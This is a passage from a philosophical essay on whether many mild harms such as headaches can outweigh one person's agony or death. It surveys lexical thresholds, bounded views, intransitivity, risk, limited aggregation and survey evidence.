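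Even a real gap in intensity between agony and milder pain would leave a problem with duration. Bentham's Bulldog suggests shortening an hour of severe pain one second at a time while multiplying the number of people who have it. If each step makes things worse, some number of one-second agonies is worse than the original hour. To stop the chain there, defenders of the threshold view must accept that a single second of agony is worse than any number of years of the next most intense pain. They can avoid this by requiring agony to last a minimum time, but then one extra second can determine whether milder pains can outweigh it.

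A defender could say that the threshold is vague. The spectrum argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing them all does. We reject the conclusion that a heap always remains, even though we cannot name the grain that made the difference. Someone equally sure that no number of headaches can equal agony might say that one of the 867 steps fails, but that there is no fact about which one.

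The comparison with heaps is limited because little depends on whether a borderline pile is called a heap, whereas a pain's place relative to the threshold determines whether any number of milder pains could outweigh it. Schönherr also argues that clear cases count against Dorsey's view. A million people could have serious migraines for a month without any of them coming close to losing a life project, and this would still seem worse than Bob having to play the flute.

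### Several weaker breaks

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that a threshold view doesn't need a break as sharp as the one between Bob and everybody else. They state their results for good things, and Vinding's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020) restates the central one for suffering. There is a strong break between two pains if one case of the worse pain is worse than any number of cases of the milder one. There is a weak break if some number of cases of the worse pain, perhaps three or a million, is worse than any number of the milder one.

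A chain can have a strong break between its two ends without having one between any neighbours. In an example that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use, each further item of the same kind counts half as much as the one before. Applied to three levels of pain, their figures give these totals:

| Pain | One person | Two people | Three people | Any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | Less than 10 |
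| Moderate | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | Less than 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | Less than 4 |

In this example, three moderate pains are worse than one severe pain, and three mild pains are worse than one moderate pain, but no number of mild pains is as bad as one severe pain. The spectrum argument fails because its second step replaces three moderate pains, which total 5.25, with nine mild ones, which total less than 4. Replacing one person's moderate pain with mild pain for three people makes things worse, but doing the same for all three people in moderate pain at once makes things better.

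Vinding suggests how this might work with real suffering. Perhaps enough stubbed toes can outweigh one second of torment, but not several seconds. He compares this to the view of the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, who gives priority to extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration. If the required duration is less than an hour, the person's agony takes priority over any number of headaches.

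However, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also proved that if "at least as bad as" is transitive and any two outcomes can be compared, a chain with a weak break between its ends must have a weak break between some pair of neighbours. So there must be two pains only 1 per cent apart where some number of people with the worse pain would be worse than any number with the milder one. If that number were a million, a million people with the worse pain would outweigh 10^867 people with the milder one. This is less shocking than giving one person that much weight, but it is still hard to accept.

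The break remains even if some outcomes can't be compared. For at least one pair of neighbouring pains, there must still be some number of people with the worse pain such that no number of people with the milder pain would be a worse outcome.

A chain with only weak breaks must also violate independence, the principle that replacing part of an outcome with something at least as bad always leaves the whole at least as bad. In the table, exchanging one moderate pain for three mild ones makes things worse if nobody else is in pain, but better if ten other people already have mild pains. If independence holds, every weak break is also a strong one, so the chain again has a sharp threshold.

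Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see two possible responses to these results. One is to conclude that enough mild goods or harms can always outweigh greater ones. The other is to accept that a series of small changes can cross a lexical threshold, and that the two sides of a weak break need not differ greatly in value. They suggest that the second response may be unproblematic if welfare includes goods such as achievement, but find it counterintuitive for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity. The headache case involves only pain, so a threshold seems especially hard to defend there.

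### Letting extra headaches count for less

The totals in the table follow a bounded view, on which the badness of any number of mild pains stays below a ceiling. Ibrahim Dagher defends a view of this kind, although he thinks there may be about a 40 per cent chance that the additive view is right. A simple version gives the total badness of *n* headaches as:

total badness = 1 − 1/2^*n*

Suppose one headache has a badness of 0.5 and each further headache adds half as much as the one before. Two headaches then have a badness of 0.75, and ten have about 0.999. If the agony has a badness of 2, no number of headaches can be even half as bad. But the tenth headache adds only about a thousandth, and the hundredth adds about 10^−30. If a hundred people already have headaches, sparing the next thousand people theirs reduces the total badness by almost nothing.

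A gentler discount only postpones this problem. Suppose the agony is 6,000 times as bad as the first headache, and each headache counts for less than the one before by a fixed proportion. To keep the total below the agony however many headaches there are, that proportion must be at least 1/6,000. After 60,000 headaches, the next one then counts for at most about 1/22,000 as much as the first.

Smith objects in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that this values different people's wellbeing differently. A defender might reply that no particular person's headache is the 60,000th, and that every headache could count for an equal share of the total. That treats everyone alike, but it makes each person's headache matter less because other people have headaches too.

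The people whose headaches count toward the total can be anywhere. Suppose the bystander can spare either one person a stubbed toe, with a badness of 0.1, or five people a headache. If nobody else has a headache, the five headaches have a total badness of about 0.97, so it is better to prevent them. Now suppose ten people in a distant galaxy have headaches that nobody can prevent. The five headaches then add less than 0.001 to the total, so it is better to prevent the stubbed toe. The bystander can't tell which pain is worse until he knows how many people in other galaxies have headaches, even though his choice doesn't affect them.

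The implications are worse if severe pains have a ceiling too. If enough people were being tortured far away, torturing many more people on Earth would hardly make things worse. Vinding mentions a version in which mildly bad lives have a ceiling but extremely bad ones don't. This avoids the conclusion about torture, but then some pain in the chain must have a ceiling while the next, slightly worse pain has none. Enough people with the worse pain would outweigh any number with the milder one, so the weak break returns.

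One advantage of a ceiling is that tiny chances of astronomical numbers of headaches can't dominate every decision. But many opponents of the additive view seem to believe that the agony is worse than any number of headaches, even when each is as bad as the first. A bounded view doesn't capture this belief, because it ranks the agony as worse only by counting later headaches for less. If each were as bad as the first, enough of them would outweigh the agony.

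### Giving up transitivity

The moral philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "worse than" is not transitive. In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Rachels offers counterexamples involving nine bad headaches and long periods of pain. Temkin's explanation is that different factors can matter in different comparisons. The number of sufferers matters a great deal when two pains are nearly equal, but perhaps only severity matters when one is agony and the other is a headache. Every step in the chain could then make things worse without the last outcome being worse than the first.

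This approach keeps the two judgements that people find most convincing, but it can leave someone with no best option. Take three outcomes from the chain: one person in agony, a crowd in moderate pain, and a vast crowd with headaches. Suppose that the moderate pains are worse than the agony, the headaches worse than the moderate pains, and the agony worse than the headaches. Whichever outcome a bystander chooses, one of the others is better. Dorsey thinks it is surely a defect in a moral theory if everything a person can do is wrong.

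Someone with these preferences could also be exploited. If he is about to cause the headaches, he should be willing to pay a penny to switch to the moderate pains, another to switch to the agony, and a third to switch back to the headaches. He would then be back where he started, but three pence poorer. He could refuse one of the trades because he sees where they lead or remembers what he has already paid. But Bentham's Bulldog objects that whether a trade is worth making shouldn't depend on how he came to have his current option or on which good offers might follow.

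Transitivity is also tied to the idea that improving each part of a world improves the whole, as long as the parts don't affect one another. Imagine two worlds, each with two distant galaxies. The first world has the one agony in one galaxy and the moderate pains in the other, while the second has the moderate pains in one and the headaches in the other. The first world seems better, because the agony is better than the moderate pains in one galaxy and the moderate pains are better than the headaches in the other. But the second world seems better too, because both worlds contain the moderate pains and the headaches are better than the agony.

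Rejecting transitivity doesn't avoid a sharp break. If it did, these problems might be worth accepting. Bentham's Bulldog credits Theron Pummer with the argument, which compares the original agony directly with each level of pain in the chain. Some number of pains 1 per cent milder than the agony would be worse than it, but on this view no number of headaches would be. So there must be a level at which enough pains could outweigh the agony, while at the next, slightly milder level no number could. The argument doesn't rely on transitivity, so it still applies if we reject transitivity. This seems to me the strongest objection to Temkin and Rachels's approach, because avoiding such a break was one of the main reasons to take it.

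### Any chance of agony

So far every outcome has been certain. Suppose instead that the bystander can either prevent a billion headaches or remove some chance that one person will suffer an hour of agony. If agony is worse than any number of headaches, how large must that chance be for removing it to be better? Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that all three possible answers are bad.

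If any chance of agony above zero takes priority over mild pain, mild pain hardly ever matters in practice, because almost everything people do slightly changes somebody's risk of agony. Huemer applies the same reasoning to the view that great art is worth more than any amount of lesser goods. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and money, so that view implies that all charitable donations should go to art. If instead agony takes priority only when it is certain, it never does, because nothing is ever completely certain.

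The remaining answer is to set a limit, say a 1 per cent risk of agony. Suppose two acts would each prevent a vast number of headaches, and each carries an independent 0.9 per cent risk of causing somebody agony. Under this limit, each act is worth doing, whether or not the bystander does the other. But doing both carries a risk of about 1.8 per cent, which no number of prevented headaches can justify.

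One could apply the limit to everything the bystander does over time, so that the first act uses up most of the risk he is allowed. Huemer replies with an example about juries. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to convict someone when the risk that they are innocent passes some limit. A jury that has already convicted someone on less than certain evidence would then need stronger evidence against the next defendant than a new jury would. If other juries' verdicts also counted, the standard of proof would rise with every trial in the country.

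Applying the limit separately to each potential victim has even stranger results. In another of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10 per cent per person, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, since no resident has more than a 10 per cent chance of dying.

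Smith thinks lexical views can do better if we separate two problems. He considers the related view that a death outweighs any number of headaches. A doctor has three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease, but their risks of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and almost nothing. If death is infinitely bad, the drugs are equally bad, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite.

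The solution is to give each outcome two numbers, one for deaths and one for headaches, and to compare headaches only when deaths are tied. A death becomes (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The safest drug has the lowest expected number of deaths, so the doctor should choose it. The same method works for agony, which shows that a lexical view doesn't require agony to be infinitely bad. But it doesn't solve Huemer's problem, because even the smallest difference in the first number still outweighs any difference in the second.

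Smith follows the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach in allowing people to ignore risks below some threshold, such as 1 in 5 million. Driving to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache could then be permissible, even if no number of headaches outweighs a death. But Smith describes a pile of ten million identical pills, of which one is deadly and the rest cure headaches. Giving a friend one of the pills carries a 1 in 10 million risk of killing them, so the rule allows it. If people gave each pill to a different friend for the same reason, one friend would certainly die.

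The rule also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we treat each pill as a separate possibility, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and under the rule we would ignore them all. Smith instead proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, rather than how improbable it is. A fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal, while picking the poisoned pill is presumably no more abnormal than picking any other. This separates the two cases, but it means we may sometimes ignore one risk of death and not another that is equally likely.

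Small steps also cause trouble for views about risk. It seems worth taking some small risk of a slightly worse outcome to get a slightly better one. If that holds for every pair of neighbours in the chain, it is hard to deny that some tiny risk of agony is worth taking to avoid a headache. Temkin had argued that the premises behind this reasoning are inconsistent with the view that some risks are never worth taking. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) found a flaw in his proof and offered a better one, but suspected that the assumption about neighbouring outcomes is false. Rejecting that assumption saves the lexical view but adds another break in the chain, a point where no risk of the slightly worse outcome, however small, is worth taking to get the slightly better one.

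All these difficulties disappear if agony has a large but finite weight, because a 1 per cent chance of agony then has a hundredth of that weight. But a finite weight also means that enough headaches would outweigh the agony.

### Can we trust our judgement about the headaches?

Opponents of lexical views think we should accept that enough mild pains can outweigh agony, because the intuition that they can't is unreliable. Nobody can picture 10^867 people, when the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. People barely react to differences between very large numbers, as in the example of the 2,000 and 200,000 birds. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a billion years of torture strikes us as hardly worse than a million, although it is a thousand times as long. If we can't feel that difference, our sense that no number of headaches could matter enough may just reflect our failure to grasp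 how large the numbers are.

The difficulty of imagining large numbers also weakens the argument's own first premise. At the 600th step, we have to judge that it is better for 10^599 people to have one pain than for 10^600 people to have a slightly milder one, and no one can picture those crowds either. A supporter of the argument can reply that we only need to imagine one person and the ten who replace them, since the same exchange happens throughout the crowd. But that assumes independence, which bounded views and views with only weak breaks reject. Still, the difficulty seems to weaken the lexical side more, because no one has to imagine a crowd to think that distant strangers don't affect how bad a headache is.

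Bentham's Bulldog also thinks we should generally trust broad principles over judgements about particular cases. If our intuitions are right 90 per cent of the time, even a true principle that applies to a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten, so a single apparent counterexample shows little. But the spectrum argument needs its first premise to hold at all 867 steps. The premise could be right about nearly every case we check, and the argument would still fail if it were false at one step. The better reason to accept the premise is that any failure would have to be enormous. At that step, no increase of tenfold or more in the number of sufferers would make up for a 1 per cent reduction in their pain.

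Lexical views can also explain the intuition without mentioning large numbers. However many people have headaches, none of them is suffering terribly, so someone who thinks terrible suffering is a different kind of evil will not change their mind if more people have headaches. But pain seems to vary by degrees, so wherever a lexical view says terrible suffering begins, a pain just below that line will be almost the same as one just above it.

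A reader of Bentham's Bulldog offered another explanation. Almost anyone would accept a dust speck to save a stranger from torture, and so would everyone in the crowd. Most people would probably also accept a mild headache to spare someone an hour of agony. But each volunteer is comparing only one headache with the agony, and one headache is less bad even under the additive rule. Their willingness doesn't show that all the headaches together are less bad.

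The intuition might instead show that no one in the crowd has a complaint comparable to that of the person in agony. Smith notes that some people would prefer this explanation. On this view, enough headaches may be worse in total than a death, but we may still have to prevent the death. The intuition would then be correct about whom to help and mistaken only about which outcome is worse.

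## Counting only harms of comparable size

Many people who would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches would still prevent a million people from being paralysed rather than save one life. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) tries to explain the similar judgements that we should spare a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but should save that person before sparing any number of people a very minor harm.

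Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements. Its supporters mostly treat it as a view about whom to help. For example, Liao and Lim (2024) stay neutral on which outcomes are better in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*.

Scanlon's contractualism easily explains the judgement about headaches, because it compares individuals' objections in pairs. The person in agony has a stronger objection than anyone with a headache, and a billion people with headaches can't pool theirs. But the same comparison gives the wrong answer about paralysis. Death is worse for a person than paralysis, so a person facing death has the strongest objection even if a million others face paralysis.

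Pairwise comparison has trouble even with equal harms. Suppose a rescuer can save either Alice or both Bea and Carol from death. All three have equally strong objections to being left to die. Scanlon argued that Bea's claim balances Alice's, and that if the rescuer then treated the case as a tie, Carol's presence would make no difference. Michael Otsuka replied that a lottery giving Bea and Carol a two-in-three chance of being saved would also let Carol's presence make a difference.

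Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, accepts Otsuka's point but defends balancing on other grounds. He compares it to finding the larger of two sets by pairing off their members instead of counting them. If Alice is on one side and Bea and Carol are on the other, Alice pairs with Bea, and Carol is left over. Alice can't reasonably complain, because her claim has had as much effect as one claim can have against an equal one.

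This allows numbers to count when the harms are equal, but not when some people face death and others face paralysis. To cover such cases, Scanlon suggested that a less serious harm might still be serious enough to count against a greater one, but it is difficult to say when it is.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve's answer is a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. As Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) restate it, a choice between two groups takes four steps:

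1. Rate each person's claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and discard it if it is too weak by comparison.
3. Add up the remaining claims on each side.
4. Help the side with the larger total.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against losing an arm 15, and a claim against losing a finger 2, and that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. The claim against losing a finger is then too weak to count against a death, so saving one life takes priority over saving any number of fingers. The claim against losing an arm does count, and seven such claims, at 105, outweigh a death. Claims against losing a finger also count against the loss of an arm,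 and eight of them, at 16, outweigh it.

In the headache case, the rule favors the person in agony, and this verdict depends much less on measurement than the additive rule's does. Even at the lowest ratio in the earlier table, an hour of agony is as bad as 60 headaches, so a headache is far less than a tenth as bad as the agony, and the bystander doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 60 or 600,000.

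The cut-off is sharp, though. Eleven harms that score 10 each would outweigh a death, while a billion harms that score 9.9 each would not. Lexical thresholds have the same kind of break, but this one concerns whom to help, and where it falls depends on the competing claim.

### Why a small claim should drop out

Voorhoeve bases the cut-off on how far people may put themselves first. Common-sense morality allows us to care more about our own lives than about strangers' lives. A woman wouldn't have to give up her legs to save a stranger's life, but she would have to put up with a headache. Lazar explains in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that these duties set the cut-off because you can't claim a benefit at someone else's expense if you would have had a duty to give it up for them yourself.

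The bystander can therefore justify his choice to each person with a headache. She may favour herself, but it would still be wrong for her to cure her own headache and leave a stranger to die, so she can hardly expect the bystander to do it for her. Once everyone with a headache has withdrawn their claims, only the dying person's claim is left. People who face paralysis don't have to withdraw their claims, so these conflict with the dying person's, and the bystander has to add up the claims on each side.

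Taurek relied on the same permission to favour oneself, and Parfit replied that only the person who would suffer the loss has that permission. Voorhoeve's argument seems to avoid this objection, because the bystander uses the permission only to work out which claims people can reasonably press, not to favour anyone.

It is less clear why a test for one person should settle what a million people can claim together. Each person with a headache would have to give way if hers were the only headache at stake, but it doesn't follow that she must give way when a million others would be cured along with her. Someone who adds harms will say the larger number changes what she must do. Lazar himself thinks duties of rescue can depend on numbers, so that a person may have to give up saving both her legs if that would spare enough others from losing one leg each. He limits this to harms that are relevant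 to each other, and assumes that nobody could be required to die to spare a multitude their headaches. Anyone who doubts that assumption will find the rationale unconvincing. Schönherr also criticises Voorhoeve's argument, and thinks that if the best arguments against trading lives for headaches fail, we have some reason to accept the trade.

Frances Kamm, another critic of unrestricted aggregation, appeals to respect. Steuwer develops the idea by asking what a rescuer could say to the person he leaves to die. Telling her that he was preventing many minor headaches would trivialise her death, but telling her that he was saving many people from paralysis would not. He must be able to justify himself to her, and a good justification depends on whose sake he is acting for.

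Kamm applies this even to ties. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and spare a third person a sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. Steuwer agrees, but lists Brown among several philosophers who doubt it. The doubters have a point, since one of the two will die either way, and deciding by coin toss isn't obviously more respectful to that person than deciding by the sore throat.

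### Adding a death to each side

Limited aggregation runs into trouble when people in the same group face different harms. Suppose a rescuer can save either a hundred fingers or ten arms, each belonging to a different person. If a finger counts for 2 and an arm for 15, the fingers total 200 and the arms 150, so he should save the fingers. Adding one dying person, who counts for 100, to each group reverses the choice. A finger is too minor to count against a death, but an arm still counts, so the group with the arms now totals 250 and the other group 100.

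This reversal is very strange, because the two deaths are equally bad and one person will die whatever the rescuer does. It breaks a principle that Liao and Lim, following Korbinian Rüger, call Separability\*. Under this principle, if each of two groups contains a part and we are indifferent between those parts, the choice should depend only on the other parts. Here the two deaths should cancel out, leaving the original choice between fingers and arms.

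In *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Tomlin found two related problems with counting only harms of comparable size. He asked whether a weak claim must be strong enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side or with the strongest claim on either side.

Suppose a claim counts only if it is comparable in size to the strongest claim on either side. If one dying person joins the hundred people with fingers at stake, and the ten with arms at stake stay as they are, the fingers no longer count because they are too small compared with the death on their own side. That side's total falls from 200 to 100, and it loses. This breaks what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving.

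Now suppose a claim counts only if it is comparable to the strongest claim on the other side. Ten lost arms outweigh one death by 150 to 100. If fifty people who would each lose a finger join each side, the fifty on the dying person's side count, because losing a finger is comparable to losing an arm. The other fifty don't count, because losing a finger isn't comparable to dying. The dying person's side now wins by 200 to 150. This violates Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, which requires a rescuer to give equally strong claims equal weight.

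### Steuwer's balancing of claims

Steuwer's own theory, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, is designed to avoid both of Tomlin's problems. The rescuer does the following:

1. He starts with the strongest claims and balances them against relevant claims on the other side. Several weaker claims can balance a stronger one.
2. He works down to the weaker claims. If one side has relevant claims left over, he helps that side.
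3. He checks whether anyone with a strong claim would lose only because he counted claims that are irrelevant to hers. If so, she can veto all claims of that type, on both sides.

The table compares this with the two readings of Voorhoeve's rule. Each number stands for that many people.

| Side one | Side two | Compare with strongest rival | Compare with strongest claim overall | Steuwer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
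| 100 fingers | 10 arms | One, 200 to 150 | One, 200 to 150 | One |
| 1 death, 100 fingers | 10 arms | One, 300 to 150 | Two, 150 to 100 | One |
| 1 death | 10 arms | Two, 150 to 100 | Two, 150 to 100 | Two |
| 1 death, 50 fingers | 10 arms, 50 fingers | One, 200 to 150 | Two, 150 to 100 | Two |
| 1 death, 100 fingers | 1 death, 10 arms | Two, 250 to 100 | Two, 250 to 100 | Two |
| 2 deaths, 100 fingers | 1 death, 10 arms | Two, 250 to 200 | Two, 250 to 200 | Two |

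Steuwer's theory handles both of Tomlin's cases well. In the second row, the fingers count in favor of saving the dying person, so she has no reason to veto counting them. In the fourth row, she would not be saved whether or not the fingers counted, so a veto would not help her, and all the fingers count.

But the theory's verdict still reverses when we add a death to each side, as in the fifth row. Steuwer accepts this kind of reversal because the added deaths change what the rescuer can do without disrespecting anyone. Without them, he could base his choice on the fingers. With them, doing so would mean that someone on the arms side dies for the sake of other people's fingers. This explanation is consistent, but the person dying on the fingers side would like the fingers to count, and her life matters just as much.

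The last row looks worse because the rescuer switches to the arms side even though, compared with the first row, the fingers side has gained two dying people and the arms side only one. Without the veto, he would save the fingers side.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) attacks limited aggregation in general. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart presents Horton's argument as a dilemma.

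The first horn affects theories with no veto, where a claim only has to be relevant to the claims it is matched against. Suppose a death counts for 100, a lost arm for 15 and a lost finger for 2, and a rescuer can save either one life or a thousand fingers. He should save the life. Then a hundred people who would each lose an arm join the dying person's side, and seven such people join the other side. If he matches the strongest claims first, the seven arms outweigh the death by 105 to 100, and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred arms by 2,000 to 1,500. He must now abandon the dying person, although her side has gained far more than the other.

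Hart regards this result as devastating. It violates the Principle of Net Addition, on which adding equally strong claims to both sides can't weaken the case for the side that gets more of them. A theory on which we should save the life and the hundred arms avoids this horn, but Horton argues that it then faces the second horn, for the reason shown in the table.

| | Side one | Side two | Whom to save |
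|---|---|---|---|
| First way to divide the case | 1 death | 7 arms | Two |
| | 100 arms | 1,000 fingers | Two |
| Second way to divide the case | 1 death | 1,000 fingers | One |
| | 100 arms | 7 arms | One |
| Combined case | 1 death, 100 arms | 7 arms, 1,000 fingers | One, to avoid the first horn |

If we divide the case in the first way, side two wins both choices but loses the combined case. This breaks Weak Additivity, the principle that two winning groups should still win when combined. Hart and Steuwer both point out that no limited view can avoid this problem. If we divide the case in the second way, side one wins both choices, so whichever side the rescuer saves in the combined case, his choice conflicts with the results of one of the two divisions.

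Hart therefore thinks Horton's dilemma isn't a dilemma, since a theory can avoid the first horn but not the second. He also thinks we can accept the second. We don't expect every kind of value to add up in this way. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. If claims affect one another's relevance, we should expect something similar when we combine groups.

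Not every failure of additivity can be excused this way, so Hart proposes a rule, Match by Closeness, to explain when additivity fails. The rule pairs each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. In the combined case, the seven arms on side two pair with seven of the hundred arms on side one. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, and the fingers are irrelevant to it. Hart thinks this pairing is also more respectful, because it is better to tell someone who will lose an arm that the rescuer was saving other people's arms than that he was saving fingers.

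Hart argues elsewhere that Steuwer's theory falls on a version of the first horn, and the last row of the earlier table seems to be an example. Match by Closeness apparently gets that case right. One death pairs with the other, the fingers outweigh the arms, and the second death on the fingers side is left unmatched. But if each side has only one death, the same pairing leaves a few fingers as the only unmatched claims. Whether those fingers should determine which of two dying people we save is the same question as in Kamm's sore throat case, so a supporter of limited aggregation has to settle that dispute before we can know what the rule implies.

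Horton also gives an example to show that the second horn is absurd. A rescuer has two buttons on his left, one to prevent the death and one to save the seven arms, and two on his right, one to save the hundred arms and one to save the thousand fingers. He can press one button in each pair. If he can't reach both pairs at once, he faces two separate choices and should save the seven arms and the thousand fingers. If his arms were slightly longer, he could press two buttons together, and he should then prevent the death and save the hundred arms instead. It seems ridiculous that the length of his arms should change what he should do.

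Hart replies that two choices are separate unless one limits the other. With Horton's buttons, neither choice limits the other, so the rescuer should treat them separately even if he can press two buttons at once. If the wiring meant that saving the seven arms ruled out saving the hundred, he would face a single choice even if he pressed the buttons one at a time.

This reply deals with the buttons, but the way choices are grouped still matters. A hospital that funds each pair of wards separately would save the seven arms and the thousand fingers. If it had to choose between two buildings containing the same patients, it would save the dying patient and the hundred arms. Steuwer defends this by arguing that the second choice brings different people into competition, and so changes what the hospital can say to each of them. Even so, a patient could lose treatment because of how an administrator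 divided the budget.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Limited aggregation can also produce a circle. Saving ten people from losing an arm takes priority over saving one life, saving a hundred people from losing a finger takes priority over saving the ten arms, and saving the life takes priority over saving the hundred fingers. Suppose a rescuer can help only one of these three groups. On some versions of the view, he should save the arms, because they outweigh the life and the fingers are too minor to count when a life is at stake. On his way, a boulder blocks the path to the dying person, whom he had already decided not to help. He must now turn round and save the fingers, because only the arms are left to weigh against them.

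The case comes from Norcross, and Liao and Lim use it to show that limited aggregation violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that the best option stays best when other options disappear. Steuwer's general answer is that the available options affect what a rescuer can say to the people he doesn't save. While the dying person could still be saved, she could object that saving people's fingers meant leaving her to die for the sake of fingers. Once nobody can reach her, she no longer has that objection. This is one of the better replies on behalf of limited aggregation, because the boulder changes whom the rescuer is leaving behind.

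Kowalczyk uses the circle to construct a harder puzzle. A captain has medicine for one of three islands. Without it, the only person on the first island will die, each of a thousand people on the second will lose an arm, and each of a million people on the third will lose a finger. In thick fog, the captain knows only that he is between two of the islands and that one is closer than the other. Three positions are equally likely:

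| Closer island | More remote island | Which to save on a limited view |
|---|---|---|
| One death | 1,000 arms | More remote |
| 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 fingers | More remote |
| 1,000,000 fingers | One death | More remote |

Wherever he is, limited aggregation favours the more remote island, so by statewise dominance he should head there. But each islander has a one in three chance of being saved whichever way he goes, and people on the more remote island would have a stressful wait. Everyone therefore has better prospects if he heads for the closer island, so ex ante Pareto rules out heading for the more remote one. Unlike the earlier argument about tiny risks of agony, this puzzle arises even for people who refuse to take any risks.

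The additive rule avoids the puzzle because it favours saving the million fingers over saving the one life. The closer island is then better in the third position, so the more remote island isn't better in every position.

If a supporter of limited aggregation applies the view to people's expected harms, the captain should head for the closer island. If they apply it to the harms in each possible outcome, he should head for the more remote one. Kowalczyk leaves the choice open. Heading for the closer island seems easier to justify to the islanders, since all of them would vote for it. But the captain would know that he should turn round as soon as the fog lifted, wherever he turned out to be.

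Brown surveys many formally precise versions of the Close Enough View, finds problems with them, and proposes a new one to avoid those problems. Liao and Lim use a fixed threshold instead of comparing claims with one another. They base it on what people need for activities central to a good human life, such as friendship, learning and play. Claims above the threshold always count against each other, and claims below it never count against those above. Death and the loss of a limb are above it, while liver spots and hangovers are below.

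With a fixed threshold, adding or removing other people can't make a claim relevant or irrelevant, so the circle disappears. But the threshold creates an abrupt break like those that trouble lexical views. Liao and Lim also prefer a version on which the rescuer may help either side if all the claims are below the threshold. He could then spare one person a hangover instead of sparing a million people the same hangover. This is hard to accept in a view that appeals partly because it lets numbers count.

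The remaining problems depend on the version. If relevance depends on the competing claims, the way choices are grouped can change who gets help, and choices can form a cycle. If relevance depends on a fixed threshold, there is an abrupt break at that threshold. The first version seems easier to defend, because what we can say to one person may depend on who else needs help.

### What surveys show

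Researchers have used several surveys to ask people to weigh many small health gains against a few large ones. Luptakova and Voorhoeve review the earlier surveys, most of which were small or badly suited to the question. In a 1996 study by Peter Ubel and colleagues, 42 university students said how many people would have to be cured of a lesser condition to produce the same benefit as saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. When the condition was a minor cyst, 40.5 per cent said that no number would be enough, compared with 4.8 per cent when it was a benign brain tumour that caused debilitating headaches. But the students were comparing total benefits, not saying whom they would help.

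Damschroder and colleagues (2007) asked 827 people, chosen to represent the US population, which of two groups they would cure. Forty per cent would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than any number of people, up to a million, of paralysis in one foot. Only 7 per cent still always chose the ten when the larger group had paraplegia. Paralysis in one foot is still fairly serious, though, so the study may have missed people who think that enough cases of it could outweigh quadriplegia but that no number of headaches could.

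Luptakova and Voorhoeve therefore included a much milder condition in their own online survey of people in the UK. They described a fatal autoimmune disorder, paraplegia, and a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. After removing people who didn't rank the three in that order of severity, and a few faulty responses, they had 389 respondents.

Each respondent advised a health director who could fund only one of two programmes. At first, both programmes would cure 100 people. Respondents who chose the programme for the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally good, or that no number would be enough.

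Against the nail disease, 71 per cent said that no number would be enough. Against paraplegia, 13 per cent did. But these figures don't mean that most people accept limited aggregation, because a respondent's two answers have to fit together. Luptakova and Voorhoeve sorted the pairs of answers as follows, treating people who gave equal priority to two conditions leniently if they considered them close in severity:

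| Pattern of answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Enough cases of either condition can outweigh the deaths | 12% |
| Enough paraplegia can outweigh the deaths, but no amount of nail disease can | 33% |
| No number of cases of either condition can outweigh the deaths | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

On a stricter classification, the share that fits limited aggregation falls to 25 per cent and the share that fits full aggregation to 10 per cent. Most of the 44 per cent gave equal priority to curing 100 people of conditions that differed in severity. They may believe in equal access to treatment or have wanted to avoid a painful choice. Some may have doubted that death is much worse than paraplegia, since respondents on average rated the two only about 23 points apart on a 100-point scale of how hard each condition is to live with.

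The survey is decent evidence that limited aggregation is more popular than full aggregation, but not that most people hold it. It can't show whether respondents used a fixed threshold or compared claims with each other, and it covered only three conditions and gave respondents no chance to discuss them. It also doesn't show why people refused to put curing many cases of nail disease ahead of preventing deaths. They may have been thinking about whether they could justify that choice to the dying, or they may have failed to grasp how bad a vast number of minor ailments would be. A useful follow-up would ask the same people whether someone may cure her own nail disease rather than save a stranger's life. If Voorhoeve's rationale explains their answers, the harms they refuse to add up against a death should be those they think a person must bear to save a stranger's life.

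The Netherlands has adopted a form of limited aggregation in health policy. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, the Dutch authority gives conditions that deprive a patient of less than 0.1 quality-adjusted life years per year no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment. Above that level, it accepts higher costs for more severe conditions, from €20,000 to €80,000 per quality-adjusted life year. By contrast, a Norwegian committee proposed counting gains to the most severely ill up to three times as much as gains to people with small health burdens. Like any finite weight, this only raises the number of small gains needed to outweigh a large one.

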